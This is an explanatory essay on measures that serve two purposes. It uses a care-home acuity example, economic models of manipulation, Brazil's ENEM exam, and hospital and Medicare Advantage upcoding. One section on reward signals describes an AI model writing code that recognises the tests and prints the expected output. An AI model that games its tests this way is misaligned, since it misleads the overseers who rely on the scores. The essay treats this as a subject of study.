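# Measurements that serve two purposes and the distortions that follow

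## What it means for one measurement to serve two purposes

Governments, insurers, schools and companies often use a single measurement for more than one decision. A hospital's diagnosis codes go into both the patient's record and the bill. Parents use a school test to see how their child is doing, and the state may use the same test to decide which schools to penalise. When the people who produce a number gain from one of those decisions, they have a reason to push it up, which makes it less useful to everyone else who relies on it. Economists, sociologists and management writers have studied this problem for decades, with many examples from health care. AI developers now face a version of it when they train a model to raise a score and then use that score to judge how good the model is.

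In an invented case, Mrs Ellis, who is 84, has just moved into a care home after a fall. In her first week, a nurse who works for the home fills in a form with ten items, including walking, washing, eating and memory. The nurse scores each item from 0 to 4, where 4 means that Mrs Ellis cannot manage without help. Her total is 20 out of 40. This total is an acuity score, a rating of how much nursing or personal care a patient or resident needs.

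The home's office sends the form to the government agency that subsidises the home. The agency pays the home $180 a day for a total from 16 to 20 and $215 for a total from 21 to 25. The office also gives a copy to the manager who draws up the roster, and she allows 170 minutes of staff time a day for each resident in the lower band and 200 for each resident in the higher one. The agency and the manager both rely on the nurse's total, since neither has examined Mrs Ellis.

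Mrs Ellis crosses her room alone on most mornings and wants an arm to lean on by evening. For walking, the form gives 2 points for "sometimes needs help" and 3 for "usually needs help", and either is a fair description of her. The nurse chose 2. Had she chosen 3, the total would have been 21 and the home would have received another $35 a day, or $12,775 over a year.

The form is a dual-purpose measure, meaning one assessment whose result feeds two decisions, at least one of which matters to whoever can influence the result. Having two uses does no damage by itself. A ward can use the same thermometer reading to treat a patient and to count fevers, because nobody on the ward gains from a fever. The care home does gain from a high score, which makes it the paid party, the person or organisation whose income depends on the score. The strength of the temptation depends on the stakes, meaning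 how much the paid party gains, across all uses of the score, when the score rises by one unit. One use can increase or reduce the gain from another. The extra point for walking is worth the full $35 a day to the home if nobody checks the roster, but only $10 if the home really has to supply the extra half hour of care, which costs it $25.

### What people do with a score

Robert Behn of Harvard points out that performance data achieve nothing until somebody uses them, so an account of any measure should start with its uses. A score like Mrs Ellis's has roughly four. The first is to inform, as when her doctor reads it to learn how she is, or a ministry reads thousands of such scores to learn whether residents are getting frailer. The roster manager uses it to allocate staff, the agency uses it to set payments, and an inspector may use it to judge the home.

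A home full of frail residents will have more falls and deaths than a home full of fit ones, however good its nurses are. A fair inspector therefore corrects for case mix, the composition of a provider's patients by need and expected cost. Often the only source for the case mix is the same set of forms used to set the subsidy, so a home that scores its residents high on arrival collects a larger subsidy and also looks better at inspection. Health insurance uses a measure similar to the acuity score, called the risk score, which is computed from a person's age and diagnoses, predicts the cost of care, and scales payment to the insurer.

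*Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (Austin, 1996) offers a coarser division that is more useful for this subject. Organisations use motivational measurement, such as sales bonuses and merit pay, to change what the measured people do. They use informational measurement to find something out, and this works best when the measured people behave as if nobody were measuring them. Austin includes under informational measurement both the study of how work gets done, in order to redesign it, and logistics, such as knowing that a print shop is about to run out of paper, and Mrs Ellis's roster belongs to this second group.

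Whether a measurement is motivational or informational depends on how it is used, not on the data. Austin's example is a figure for how far a software project has fallen behind its plan. The measurement is motivational if the company uses the figure to pick which managers get the largest raises, and informational if it uses the figure to decide whether to add programmers. Since the figure is the same either way, the managers cannot be sure which use is coming. Austin argues that workers won't believe official promises to limit the use unless they trust their managers more than workers usually do, so they prepare for the use that could hurt them. They also take hints from the design of the form. Austin quotes V. F. Ridgway, who observed in 1956 that staff probably read even a purely informational measure as a definition of which parts of the job count. Some management writers compare performance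 measures to the instruments in a cockpit. Austin replies that for the comparison to hold, the plane would need a crew of gremlins who work the wing flaps, fear being replaced, and control all the information that reaches the dials.

The subsidy for Mrs Ellis is harder to classify. The agency pays more for frailer residents because they cost more to look after. It uses the score only as information about cost and isn't trying to motivate anybody. Austin describes a similar hypothetical case, in which regulators introduce grades for fruit and vegetables so that buyers and sellers can deal by telephone, without the buyer travelling to inspect the crop. Some grades fetch a higher price and farmers respond to the price, so the grades now motivate people although nobody designed them to. Payment by need usually works this way, because the payer treats the score as a fact about the resident, while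 the home also knows that the score affects how much it is paid.

### Four reasons a score rises

Suppose the average score in Mrs Ellis's home has risen from 20 to 26 two years after the agency introduced its bands. The rise could have several quite different causes.

The residents may need more care, perhaps because fitter people now stay in their own houses longer and are older and frailer when they enter the home. In that case, the score correctly reflects the increase in need.

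Alternatively, the nurses may have begun to record problems that residents already had. Before any money depended on the form, nobody gained by recording that a resident woke confused at night, so a busy nurse left the item blank. Now she fills it in, and does so truthfully.

Judgement calls may also lean upward. Mrs Ellis's walking could be scored 2 or 3, and a nurse who picks 3 is not lying. But if every nurse in the home picks the higher score in every borderline case, the average rises even though no resident has changed.

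Finally, some entries may be false. A nurse records help at every meal for a woman who feeds herself.

An entry can be fraud only if it is false and the person who made it knew that. An auditor could re-examine every resident and find no fraud if residents' needs have grown, if nurses have started recording real conditions they used to leave out, or if nurses have interpreted ambiguous items generously.

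The usual terms do not match these cases neatly. Gaming is raising a score without a matching change in what it is meant to measure. Taken strictly, that covers every case here except real growth in need. It includes the late recording of true conditions, so the term does not necessarily imply wrongdoing. Upcoding is narrower. It means recording a patient as sicker, or a treatment as more complex, than the facts support, which raises payment. It includes both false entries and judgement calls that go further than the facts allow. Coding intensity is the number and severity of diagnoses recorded for patients of equal health, and it can be high without any false entries.

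An invented breakdown of the six-point rise in the average shows why the distinctions matter. Two points come from a real increase in frailty, two from true conditions that the nurses used to leave out, 1.5 from generous judgement, and 0.5 from false entries. A perfect fraud audit removes the false entries and lowers the average from 26 to 25.5. A ministry planner comparing the two years will still see a rise of 5.5 points, although the residents' need rose by 2.

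The planner goes wrong because everything except real growth in need changes how a score relates to a resident's actual need. A resident who scores 22 under the new habits is probably fitter than one who scored 22 under the old. Recording conditions that nurses used to omit makes the new scores more accurate. The roster manager now knows about the confusion at night and can put someone on the corridor. But it also makes comparisons with two years ago less accurate, as well as comparisons between homes if one has caught up on its records and its neighbour has not. The total doesn't show how much each cause contributed, and estimating that takes some other source of information about the residents.

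### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Two maxims from the 1970s describe what happens to numbers under this sort of pressure. One is Campbell's law, named after Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Neal (2013), in *Information Economics and Education Policy*, dates the passage to 1976; Austin cites a version from 1979.

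Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Texarkana, contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on the children's gains on a test. They taught the children the answers to questions on the test. In another anecdote, Chicago had elaborate safeguards for its vote count and hardly any for its census, yet people distrusted the votes and trusted the census. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always brought jobs, money and power, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

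Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the stock of money. Money can be measured in several ways, and each bank tended to choose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relation to national income in cash terms. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown was often worst for the measure the bank had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes the setting, Britain's troubled experience with the monetary regime it had adopted in 1971. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" with only "some limited empirical observation"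 behind it.

The sentence most people quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's restatement in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities. Her wording is catchier and broader, but Goodhart's own version fits the care home better because it concerns a relation between two quantities, which can fail even when both are counted correctly. Britain's money stock could stop predicting incomes even if statisticians measured it accurately. Similarly, every entry on the home's forms may be true, and a score of 22 may still no longer predict the same amount of care as it did two years ago. Goodhart also points out, as Strathern's sentence does not, that authorities like to report that they have met the targets they set, and so may hold back from acting when they notice manipulation.

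In Goodhart's story, the central bank chose the target and was itself misled. With a dual-purpose measure, much of the harm falls on other users who did nothing to create the incentive. The agency tied money to the form, but the roster manager and the planner also use the scores, as does a researcher who downloads them ten years later and may never learn that a subsidy depended on them. None of these users controls the payment, so none can remove the incentive. The agency can protect its budget: if scores drift up by a tenth across the country, it can cut its rates by about as much. That doesn't help the roster manager, who needs to know which residents need more help than others and can be misled when some nurses inflate scores more than others. If she has a fixed number of staff, the extra half hour that Mrs Ellis gets from a generous 3 is taken from another resident's care.

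Neal finds the same split in schools, where governments want test results both to monitor achievement and to hold teachers to account. To put fifth-grade mathematics results from 2011 and 2012 on the same scale, the testing body has to reuse some questions or try them out on pupils beforehand, which makes the test predictable. This is harmless while little depends on the results, but once rewards depend on them, teachers have a reason to coach pupils for the questions. Because class time is roughly fixed, the coaching displaces teaching. Neal says that using one assessment system for both purposes produces "two failures": the children learn less, and the public loses its record of whether achievement is rising. On this evidence Neal is willing to call Campbell's observation a law, at least in education. Neither maxim gives the size of the effect or the conditions under which it would be small,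 so economists turn to a formal model of effort and pay.

### Reward signals

In AI training, the counterpart of the subsidy is the reward signal, the number that developers train a system to increase. The model produces an answer, such as a piece of computer code, and a grader scores it. The grader may be a person, a second model or a program that runs the code against a set of tests. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats, often many thousands of times. The algorithm uses only the score. If code that recognises the tests and prints the expected output scores 1, just as code that solves the problem does, training reinforces both, even if nothing in the process corresponds to the nurse's motive.

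The reward signal serves two purposes when developers use it both to train a model and to judge how good the model has become. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe the general failure, in which people use a metric to improve a system and continue until further optimisation is useless or harmful. The metric may keep rising after that point, so developers can't detect the failure from the metric alone. They therefore want a held-out test, which is kept out of both training and the choice between model versions so that its result stays informative. The second condition is easy to forget. A developer who never trains on a test, but builds twenty versions of a model and releases whichever scores best on it, is still optimising for that test, and part of the winning version's lead will be luck.

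## Why adding a second use makes a score less accurate

The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik have a formal model of how much a score deteriorates when people have a reason to manipulate it. *Muddled Information* (2019) sets out the general theory, and *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2021) uses a version simple enough to work by hand. Their examples are borrowers who open or close accounts to improve a credit score, sellers who pay for fake reviews, and website owners who tune their pages for search engines. The same reasoning applies to a care home that fills in its own forms.

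### How many points the home adds

Two numbers describe each home. The first, η (eta), is the average score its residents would get if nothing depended on the form. Frankel and Kartik call this the natural action, and for now we can treat it as the truth. The second, γ (gamma), is the home's gaming ability, or how strongly it responds when a higher score brings a gain. A home may have a high γ because its staff know the form well, it has time to spend on paperwork, or it has few scruples.

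Two other numbers, m and s, are the same for all homes. The first, m, measures how easy the score is to manipulate. It is higher for an item that asks whether a resident "sometimes" or "usually" needs help than for her weight on a scale. The second, s, is the total stakes across all uses of the score.

The home decides how many points, b, to add. It gains s for each point, so s·b in all. Frankel and Kartik assume that the cost of manipulation grows with the square of b, and is b²/(2mγ). The first point is then almost free and each further point costs more than the one before. That seems reasonable for a care form: choosing 3 over 2 for Mrs Ellis's walking takes no effort and carries little risk, whereas ten extra points would need false entries that an inspector could spot. The home therefore picks the b that maximises

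s·b − b²/(2mγ)

A small further increase in b brings in s per point and costs b/(mγ) per point. The home keeps adding until the two are equal, which happens at b = m·s·γ. The score it reports is

x = η + m·s·γ

Suppose a home has γ = 2, m = 1 and s = 0.5. One extra point brings in 0.5 and costs 0.25, for a net gain of 0.25. Two extra points bring in 1 and cost 1, so the home gains nothing. One point is the best choice, which matches the formula. If the stakes double, the same home adds two points.

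The straight-line gain is a simplification, because the agency in Mrs Ellis's case pays in bands. An extra point is worth $35 a day at the edge of a band and nothing in the middle. The simplification matters less across many residents, since some of them are always near an edge.

### What the second use does to the first user

Suppose a planner wants to know which homes have the frailest residents. Reported scores differ between homes partly because the residents differ and partly because the homes differ in gaming ability. Write σ_η² for the variance of the true scores (the average squared distance from their mean) and σ_γ² for the variance of gaming ability. If η and γ are uncorrelated, so that homes with frail residents are neither better nor worse at gaming than other homes, the two sources of variation simply add up. The share of the variation in reported scores that reflects the truth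 is then

σ_η² / (σ_η² + m²s²σ_γ²)

This is also the share of the variation in true need that the planner can predict from the reported scores.

Suppose m and both variances are 1. The planner uses the scores to decide which homes get a grant for equipment, which gives the homes stakes of 0.5. The share is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. If the agency then bases its subsidy on the same scores and adds another 0.5 to the stakes, the share falls to 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The stakes have doubled, but the formula squares them, so the variation due to gaming has quadrupled. If the true averages have a standard deviation of five points on the form, the planner's typical error in estimating a home's true average rises from about 2.2 points to 3.5.

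Because s is squared, very low stakes do almost no harm. At s = 0.1 the score keeps 99% of its information. It loses 20 percentage points as s rises from 0 to 0.5, and another 30 as s rises from 0.5 to 1. An official who attaches a little money to a form that nobody cared about may see no damage, and could wrongly conclude that adding a second payment would be equally harmless.

In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik describe the planner's loss as an externality, a harm to someone other than the person who causes it. They find that showing people's actions to more observers can give existing observers worse information. The agency also loses, because its score would have been 80% informative if it had been the only user, with stakes of 0.5.

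A second use makes a score less accurate when it pushes the home in the same direction as the first, as it usually does when both bring the home money. A historian who reads the forms but has nothing to offer the home adds nothing to the stakes, s. A use that discourages high scores reduces s. If the agency checked that homes supply the staff time that goes with a high score, and this lowered the planner's 0.5 by 0.3, s would be 0.2 and the score would be 96% informative.

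The size of the loss also depends heavily on how gaming ability correlates with the true quality being measured. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation among exam candidates, because richer families can provide both better schooling and more test preparation. They find a negative correlation plausible among online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. In the example, the second use lowers the predictable share from 89% to 75% if the correlation is 0.5, and from 75% to 25% if it is −0.5. The planner usually has no way to observe this correlation.

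The example also treats the stakes as fixed, although people tend to attach more money to a score they trust. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that making a metric somewhat harder to game can increase gaming when the metric sets a price, such as a wage, a loan rate or a payment that rises with the score. This happens when gaming already causes most of the variation in the metric, because trust in the metric then grows faster than its exposure to gaming shrinks. In the terms used above, m falls but s rises by more. They don't find this effect where people compete by rank for a fixed number of places. A care subsidy resembles the price case, so a better-worded form might not reduce gaming as much as an agency hopes if the agency responds by tying more money to it.

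### Why a uniform cut is not enough

An agency that notices inflation can subtract the average inflation from every score. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, makes a uniform cut like this to private insurers' risk scores.

If the residents of two homes both truly average 20, but one home adds 2 points and the other adds 6, the homes report 22 and 26. Subtracting the average inflation of 4 from each score gives 18 and 22. This corrects the average and, roughly, the agency's total bill. But the agency now underpays the home that inflated less, overpays the other, and still sees a 4-point difference between two homes that are equally in need. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their variance, so a score that was 50% informative before the cut is still 50% informative afterward.

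The cut would work perfectly if all homes gamed equally. Ball (2024) makes this point in a related model in *Scoring Strategic Agents*. When everybody distorts by the same amount, whoever reads the score can anticipate that amount and subtract it. When people differ, the reader cannot tell somebody with a high true level and little ability to distort from somebody with a lower true level and more ability to distort. Frankel and Kartik also attribute the loss of information in their model to unequal responses to the incentive, not to gaming itself.

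If every home adds 6 points to its score, a planner who knows this loses no information. If half the homes add 6 and the other half add none, average inflation is only 3, but comparisons between homes become much less reliable. Average inflation across a country is therefore a poor guide to how much information the planner has lost. She would need to know how much inflation varies between homes.

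The same scores can be good for some comparisons and bad for others. If one nurse scores everybody on a corridor with the same bias, the roster manager can still see who there needs the most help. But that bias can mislead a planner who compares the corridor with one in another town.

Gaming that raises every score equally does harm when scores reach a ceiling. The form in Mrs Ellis's home has a maximum score of 40. If nurses add 4 points to everybody, residents whose true scores run from 36 to 40 will all show 40, and subtracting points afterwards cannot recover the differences between them. Frankel and Kartik note the same problem for tests with a maximum mark.

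### Effort moves to what is measured and paid

In the model so far, manipulation makes the information less reliable but doesn't change the care itself. Older work examines how the care changes. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. The burden on the employee depends on total effort, so an hour spent on one task makes an hour on any other harder to bear. Paying more for the measured task may make the employee work harder overall, but it also draws attention away from the tasks that bring no extra pay.

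Their main example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected the displacement Neal describes, with teachers drilling basic skills and doing less to develop curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication. Similarly, a factory worker on piece rates may produce more goods of lower quality, and if the employer checks quality, the worker may neglect the machines instead.

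The case for rewarding one activity thus weakens as the other activities that compete for the same person's time become harder to measure. A flat wage can be best even when the employer has a good, objective measure of one task and the employee would respond strongly to a bonus. Theories in which a worker has only one task had trouble explaining why flat wages are so common. But a flat wage works only if people do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that it helps to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones.

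The subsidy for Mrs Ellis in effect rewards paperwork. A nurse who spends an hour searching old notes for one more point may earn the home $35 a day. An hour spent helping Mrs Ellis practise walking earns it nothing, and could cost it money if she improves, because the form measures need. If the nurse skips the practice and Mrs Ellis gets weaker, her score rises, and the higher score is accurate. Frankel and Kartik's formula does not capture this effect, because it takes η as given.

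### An exam in Brazil

Brazil's national high school exam, the ENEM, provided an unusually good test of whether higher stakes make a score less informative. The government created it in 1998 to inform the public about how well high schools were doing, and little depended on it for the pupils. In 2009 the education ministry redesigned the exam so that universities could also use it for admission. The federal universities, which are free, prestigious and hard to get into, replaced their own entrance exams with the ENEM at different times. Those in São Paulo switched immediately, while those in Minas Gerais and Rio de Janeiro waited until 2013. Since about four in five federal students attend university in the state where they were born, the exam could matter a great deal to pupils in one state and rather little to pupils in another in the same year.

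Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, used this to separate the effect of the stakes from other changes. They studied 2.5 million final-year pupils at about 3,300 high schools where participation in the exam was consistently high because the government published results by school. Pupils there tended to sit the exam whether or not universities used it, so the mix of candidates stayed fairly constant. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in results where universities adopted the exam with the change over the same years where they had not yet done so. The estimates below are for a change from federal universities in a state using the exam for none of their places to using it for all of them.

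The first result fits the theory. The gap in average scores between private and public school pupils grew by 0.11 standard deviations, about 9% of its original size, almost entirely because private school pupils did better. Public school scores did not change significantly. With this gain, a private school pupil who would previously have just qualified for a degree programme in the middle of the state's range could now qualify for one at the 58th percentile. The gap between richer and poorer pupils grew by 0.09 standard deviations and the gap between white and non-white pupils by 0.06. Test preparation probably explains a good part of this, since the gap between public schools and private schools with a curriculum built around entrance exams grew by 0.18.

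But the scores became better at predicting how pupils would do at university. Reyes and colleagues linked the exam records to the national census of higher education and calculated the correlation between scores and later outcomes in each state and year. Among pupils who went to university, the switch raised the correlation with still being enrolled three years later by 0.033, from 0.142, and the correlation with completing the programme within five years by 0.044, from 0.071. The increases also appeared when the researchers compared students within the same degree programme, so they do not simply reflect high scorers getting into better universities. The results for wages were inconclusive, mostly because many of the students had not yet started work.

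These increases are large in relative terms, 23% and 62%, but the scores still predicted little. A correlation of 0.175 means that the scores account for about 3% of the variation in who stays enrolled, up from 2%. Even so, the correlations rose, whereas the theory set out above predicts a fall.

### Which assumption fails

The formula measures how well x predicts η, the score a pupil would get with nothing at stake. Universities care more about who will graduate, and γ may help to predict that. A pupil who can prepare for an exam for months may also be able to finish a degree. Frankel and Kartik extend their model to a decision maker who cares about a mixture of η and γ. Their advice to rely less on a manipulable score reverses once γ has enough weight.

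Their formula also shows how the worked example changes. With m and both variances at 1 and no correlation between η and γ, the score predicts the following shares of the variation in what the user wants to know:

| What the user wants to know | Stakes of 0 | Stakes of 0.5 | Stakes of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| η only | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Three parts η, one part γ | 90% | 98% | 80% |
| Equal parts η and γ | 50% | 90% | 100% |

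In the middle row, pressure helps up to a point, then harms. The Brazilian results could come from a case like the bottom row or the rising part of the middle row. Nobody has measured η and γ separately for these pupils, so we can't tell which from the data.

Reyes and colleagues examined what γ might consist of. Part of it is family background, which helps pay for test preparation and helps students stay at university. Controlling for private schooling, family income, parental education and race shrank the gain in predicting three-year enrolment by 37% and the gain for five-year completion by 60%. What remained may be work ethic or the capacity to learn new material. Pupils may also have learned something useful. Private school pupils improved in all seven areas of the mathematics exam, and across the four core subjects they tended to gain most in the skills that best predicted staying at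 university. That looks more like studying than learning tricks, and if preparation changes what a pupil knows, it isn't gaming in the strict sense.

Two features of the Brazilian case made high stakes less likely to distort the scores. First, ambitious pupils were already preparing for the universities' own entrance exams, so the switch mostly redirected their preparation towards a test that the government had designed to fit the school curriculum better. Second, candidates had to answer the questions themselves in an exam room, whereas a nurse who wants a higher acuity score can just write one down. Earlier research cited by Reyes and colleagues found narrow teaching, manipulation of who sits the test, and sometimes cheating where teachers and schools are under pressure. It also found that gains on the high-stakes test did not always appear on other tests.

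The top row of the table is more plausible for care homes, because a home's skill with the form does not make its residents frailer. The weak point is the assumption that η is the truth, because nurses left items blank before money depended on the form, much as a pupil with nothing at stake may skip hard questions. Payment can therefore improve the records at first, even if gaming later spoils comparisons between homes.

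## Diagnosis codes that decide what hospitals and insurers are paid

In American hospitals, diagnosis codes have much the same role as the form in Mrs Ellis's care home. Doctors consult the recorded diagnoses when treating patients, officials use them to count diseases and to adjust hospitals' death rates for case mix, and Medicare uses them to calculate what it pays the hospital. The hospital that assigns the codes also receives the payment. Medicare has changed its prices several times, by different amounts for different illnesses, so economists have been able to measure how much payment affects coding.

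### From a code to a payment

Medicare has paid hospitals a fixed sum per stay since 1984. Hospital staff turn the doctor's notes into codes, one for the main diagnosis and others for any further conditions. Software then uses the codes to place the patient in a diagnosis-related group, whose members' care should cost about the same. To calculate the payment, Medicare multiplies a base rate in dollars by the group's weight, which reflects the average cost of treating its patients. The payment does not depend on what the hospital spends on the patient, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011). Under the earlier system, Medicare reimbursed whatever hospitals spent, so they had little reason to economise.

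*Do Hospitals Respond to Changing Incentive Structures?* (2018) describes how Medicare reorganised the groups in 2007 to take more account of complications. Pneumonia now has three groups: without a complication, with one, and with a major one. If the base rate were $7,000 and the weights were 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3 (all invented figures), the hospital would receive $4,900, $6,300 or $9,100 for the stay.

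Say a man arrives with pneumonia and too little oxygen in his blood. The hospital receives $4,900 if the doctor writes "low oxygen", which doesn't count as a complication, and $9,100 if she writes "acute respiratory failure", which counts as a major one. The man may get the same antibiotics and oxygen either way. In borderline cases, doctors can reasonably disagree about which phrase fits, just as a nurse could score Mrs Ellis's walking 2 or 3.

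### Separating coding from illness

A hospital may put more patients into the highest-paid diagnosis groups because its patients are sicker. A good test of whether payment affects coding therefore needs a price change unrelated to patients' health. Dafny (2005) used one from 1988 in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*

At the time, about 40% of the groups came in pairs. For heart rhythm disorders, the top group covered patients who had complications or were at least 70, and the bottom group covered younger patients without complications. Uncomplicated patients turned out to cost about the same at any age, so Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. Prices rose by 11% on average in the top groups and fell by 6% in the bottom groups, and the price gap widened more in some pairs than in others. The reform affected 43% of Medicare admissions.

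Using a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991, Dafny found that hospitals moved patients into the better-paid groups, and did so more where the payment gap had widened more. This brought them an extra $330 million to $425 million a year. For-profit hospitals responded most strongly. Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more patients with the conditions whose prices had risen, or gave those patients more operations, longer stays or more days in intensive care. Hospitals instead spent the extra money on care for patients in all the groups.

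These results don't show how many of the new codes were false. Before 1988, a hospital gained nothing by recording a complication for a patient of 75, because his age already put him in the top group. Once the age rule ended, recording the same complication earned the hospital more money. Some of the shift may come from hospitals recording true conditions that they used to leave out, as the nurses did with confusion at night. The link with the size of the price gap shows that hospitals were responding to money, but they could have done so by keeping honest records of more conditions, by exaggerating, or both.

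Payment rules can also distort records of birth weight, which leaves less room for interpretation than a diagnosis. Germany began paying hospitals by diagnosis group in 2003. For premature babies, the group depends partly on birth weight, and the payment jumps when the weight falls below any of eight thresholds. *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?* (Jürges and Köberlein, 2015) uses German birth statistics from 1996 to 2010 and hospital data from 2006 to 2011. If one threshold lies at 1,500 grams, about as many babies should weigh 1,490 grams as 1,510. A surplus on the lighter side that appears only after 2003 must come from the way hospitals record weights. An earlier version, *First Do No Harm. Then Do Not Cheat* (2013), estimates that hospitals moved at least 12,000 babies into a lighter class and gained over €100 million, or roughly €8,000 a baby.

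Hospital staff tended to record the frailer babies' weights as below the line, and frail babies probably cost more to treat than others of the same weight. The payments may therefore have come closer to the cost of care, even as the recorded weights became less accurate. Anyone who later uses German birth weights to study something else has to work with those errors and gains nothing from any improvement in the payments.

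A third approach is to follow the same patient from one hospital to another. *Association of Insurance Mix and Diagnostic Coding Practices* does this in New York State for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The same patient is 2.5 percentage points more likely to receive at least one commonly upcoded secondary diagnosis at a hospital where 40% of patients have private insurance than at one where 10% do. The share of private patients made no difference for diagnoses that earlier researchers considered unlikely to be upcoded. This is evidence against the patient simply being sicker when at the hospital with more private patients, since that should have led to more diagnoses of both sorts. The effect is modest, given that 59% of all admissions had at least one of the commonly upcoded diagnoses, and other states may differ from New York.

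### Risk scores in Medicare Advantage

Diagnosis codes also decide what private insurers receive under Medicare Advantage, a programme that covered 55% of eligible Medicare members in 2025. Traditional Medicare pays hospitals and doctors directly, but in Medicare Advantage the government pays an insurer a yearly sum for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. A flat sum would reward insurers for signing up healthy people and avoiding sick ones, so the government scales it by each member's risk score. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, projects total payments of $615 billion for 2026, an average of $16,242 a member.

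*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, works through an example. Mr Smith is 73 and has type 2 diabetes and heart failure. His insurer gets $12,000 a year for a member of average risk, who has a score of 1. The government's model gives Mr Smith points for his age and sex, for each disease, and for having both diseases, and these add up to 1.034. The Medicare agency divides this by 1.067 to keep the national average near 1, then takes off 5.9%, a cut it applies to every insurer to allow for heavier coding. The result is 0.912, so the insurer receives $10,943.

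If the insurer then searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, his points rise to 1.220, his final score to 1.076 and the payment to $12,911. The extra diagnosis is worth almost $2,000 a year to the insurer, whether or not it changes his care.

Even a true diagnosis can cause an overpayment, because the agency estimates the points from people in traditional Medicare, where doctors have much less reason to list every condition. *Upcoding in medicare* explains that a doctor's fee for an office visit there depends on the complexity of the visit, not the diagnosis.

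Suppose 100 people in traditional Medicare each cost $8,000 a year, except that 20 of them have a disease that adds $5,000. Their doctors record the disease in only 10 of the 20. The other 10 are counted among the people without the disease, which raises that group's average cost to about $8,556 and makes the disease appear to add only $4,444. Now suppose an insurer enrols 100 people with the same health and costs, and correctly records all 20 cases. Medicare pays it $8,556 for each person plus $4,444 for each of the 20, about $944,000 in all. The same people would have cost traditional Medicare $900,000. The insurer is overpaid by almost 5% because the payment rates are based on traditional Medicare's records, which miss half the cases.

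### Where the extra diagnoses come from

Insurers have several ways to find diagnoses. They can look for clues in a member's old claims and prescriptions, since somebody who takes insulin probably has diabetes. Some send doctors a form that lists the suspected conditions, and pay for each completed form or each code submitted. Others pay medical groups a percentage of the insurer's revenue, so that the doctors also gain from a higher score. Some insurers buy the medical groups.

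Meyers and colleagues (2025), in a working paper that MedPAC describes, tracked patients whose doctor joined a corporate primary care practice. The patients' risk scores rose 25% after two years and 35% after five. But the patients did not use more care, and risk scores computed from their prescriptions did not rise. Patients who had become that much sicker would probably have needed more drugs or treatment.

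Two methods account for about half of the difference in coding between private insurers and traditional Medicare. One is the chart review, in which the insurer searches medical records for diagnoses that doctors did not put on their claims. In records from 2022, MedPAC counted 9.0 million conditions that appeared only in a chart review, with no other record of treatment that year. It estimates that chart reviews brought insurers $24 billion in 2023.

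The other method is the health risk assessment, a review of a member's health that sometimes relies on what the member reports. Assessments recorded 5.7 million conditions that appeared nowhere else and brought in $15 billion. Insurers often carry them out in members' homes, but home visits produced only about a fifth of that money, and the rest came from assessments at annual check-ups. MedPAC estimates that the two methods together brought in about $34 billion, less than the sum of the separate figures, presumably because they overlap.

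The payment an insurer receives for a diagnosis is meant to cover the cost of treatment. When a diagnosis leads to no treatment that year, the insurer gets the money without a matching cost, even if the patient does have the condition.

### How much is coding and how much is selection

Geruso and Layton (2020) used county data to estimate the effect of coding on risk scores. When people in a county switch from traditional Medicare to private insurers, the health of the county's whole Medicare population stays the same, so if the average risk score rises as more people switch, the likely cause is coding. Geruso and Layton found that scores rose about 6% faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after people joined a private plan, and about 2% faster in the second.

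MedPAC uses a simpler method. It assumes that people who match on age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and whether they live in an institution are, on average, equally sick in both programmes, and it attributes any remaining difference in risk scores to coding. By this method, private insurers' members scored 17% higher than similar people in traditional Medicare in 2023 and 14% higher in 2024, and MedPAC projects 10% for 2026. The 5.9% cut removes more than half of that, leaving about 4%, or $22 billion.

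MedPAC estimates that in 2026 the government will pay 14% more for private insurers' members, or $76 billion, than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. Favourable selection accounts for $57 billion and coding for about $22 billion. Together they exceed the total because, without them, private plans would have cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare. Favourable selection occurs when people who cost less than their risk score predicts are more likely to join a private plan. For example, someone with diabetes and heart failure who avoids doctors has the same score as someone with the same diseases who sees a doctor every month, and may mind less if a plan restricts the choice of doctors. The government overpays for the first person even if every code is correct.

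Insurers spend much of the $76 billion on dental care, lower charges and other extras that attract members, so it is not all profit. But MedPAC estimates that the $76 billion adds $11 billion to Medicare premiums in 2026, or roughly $175 a person, and people in traditional Medicare pay this too without getting the extras.

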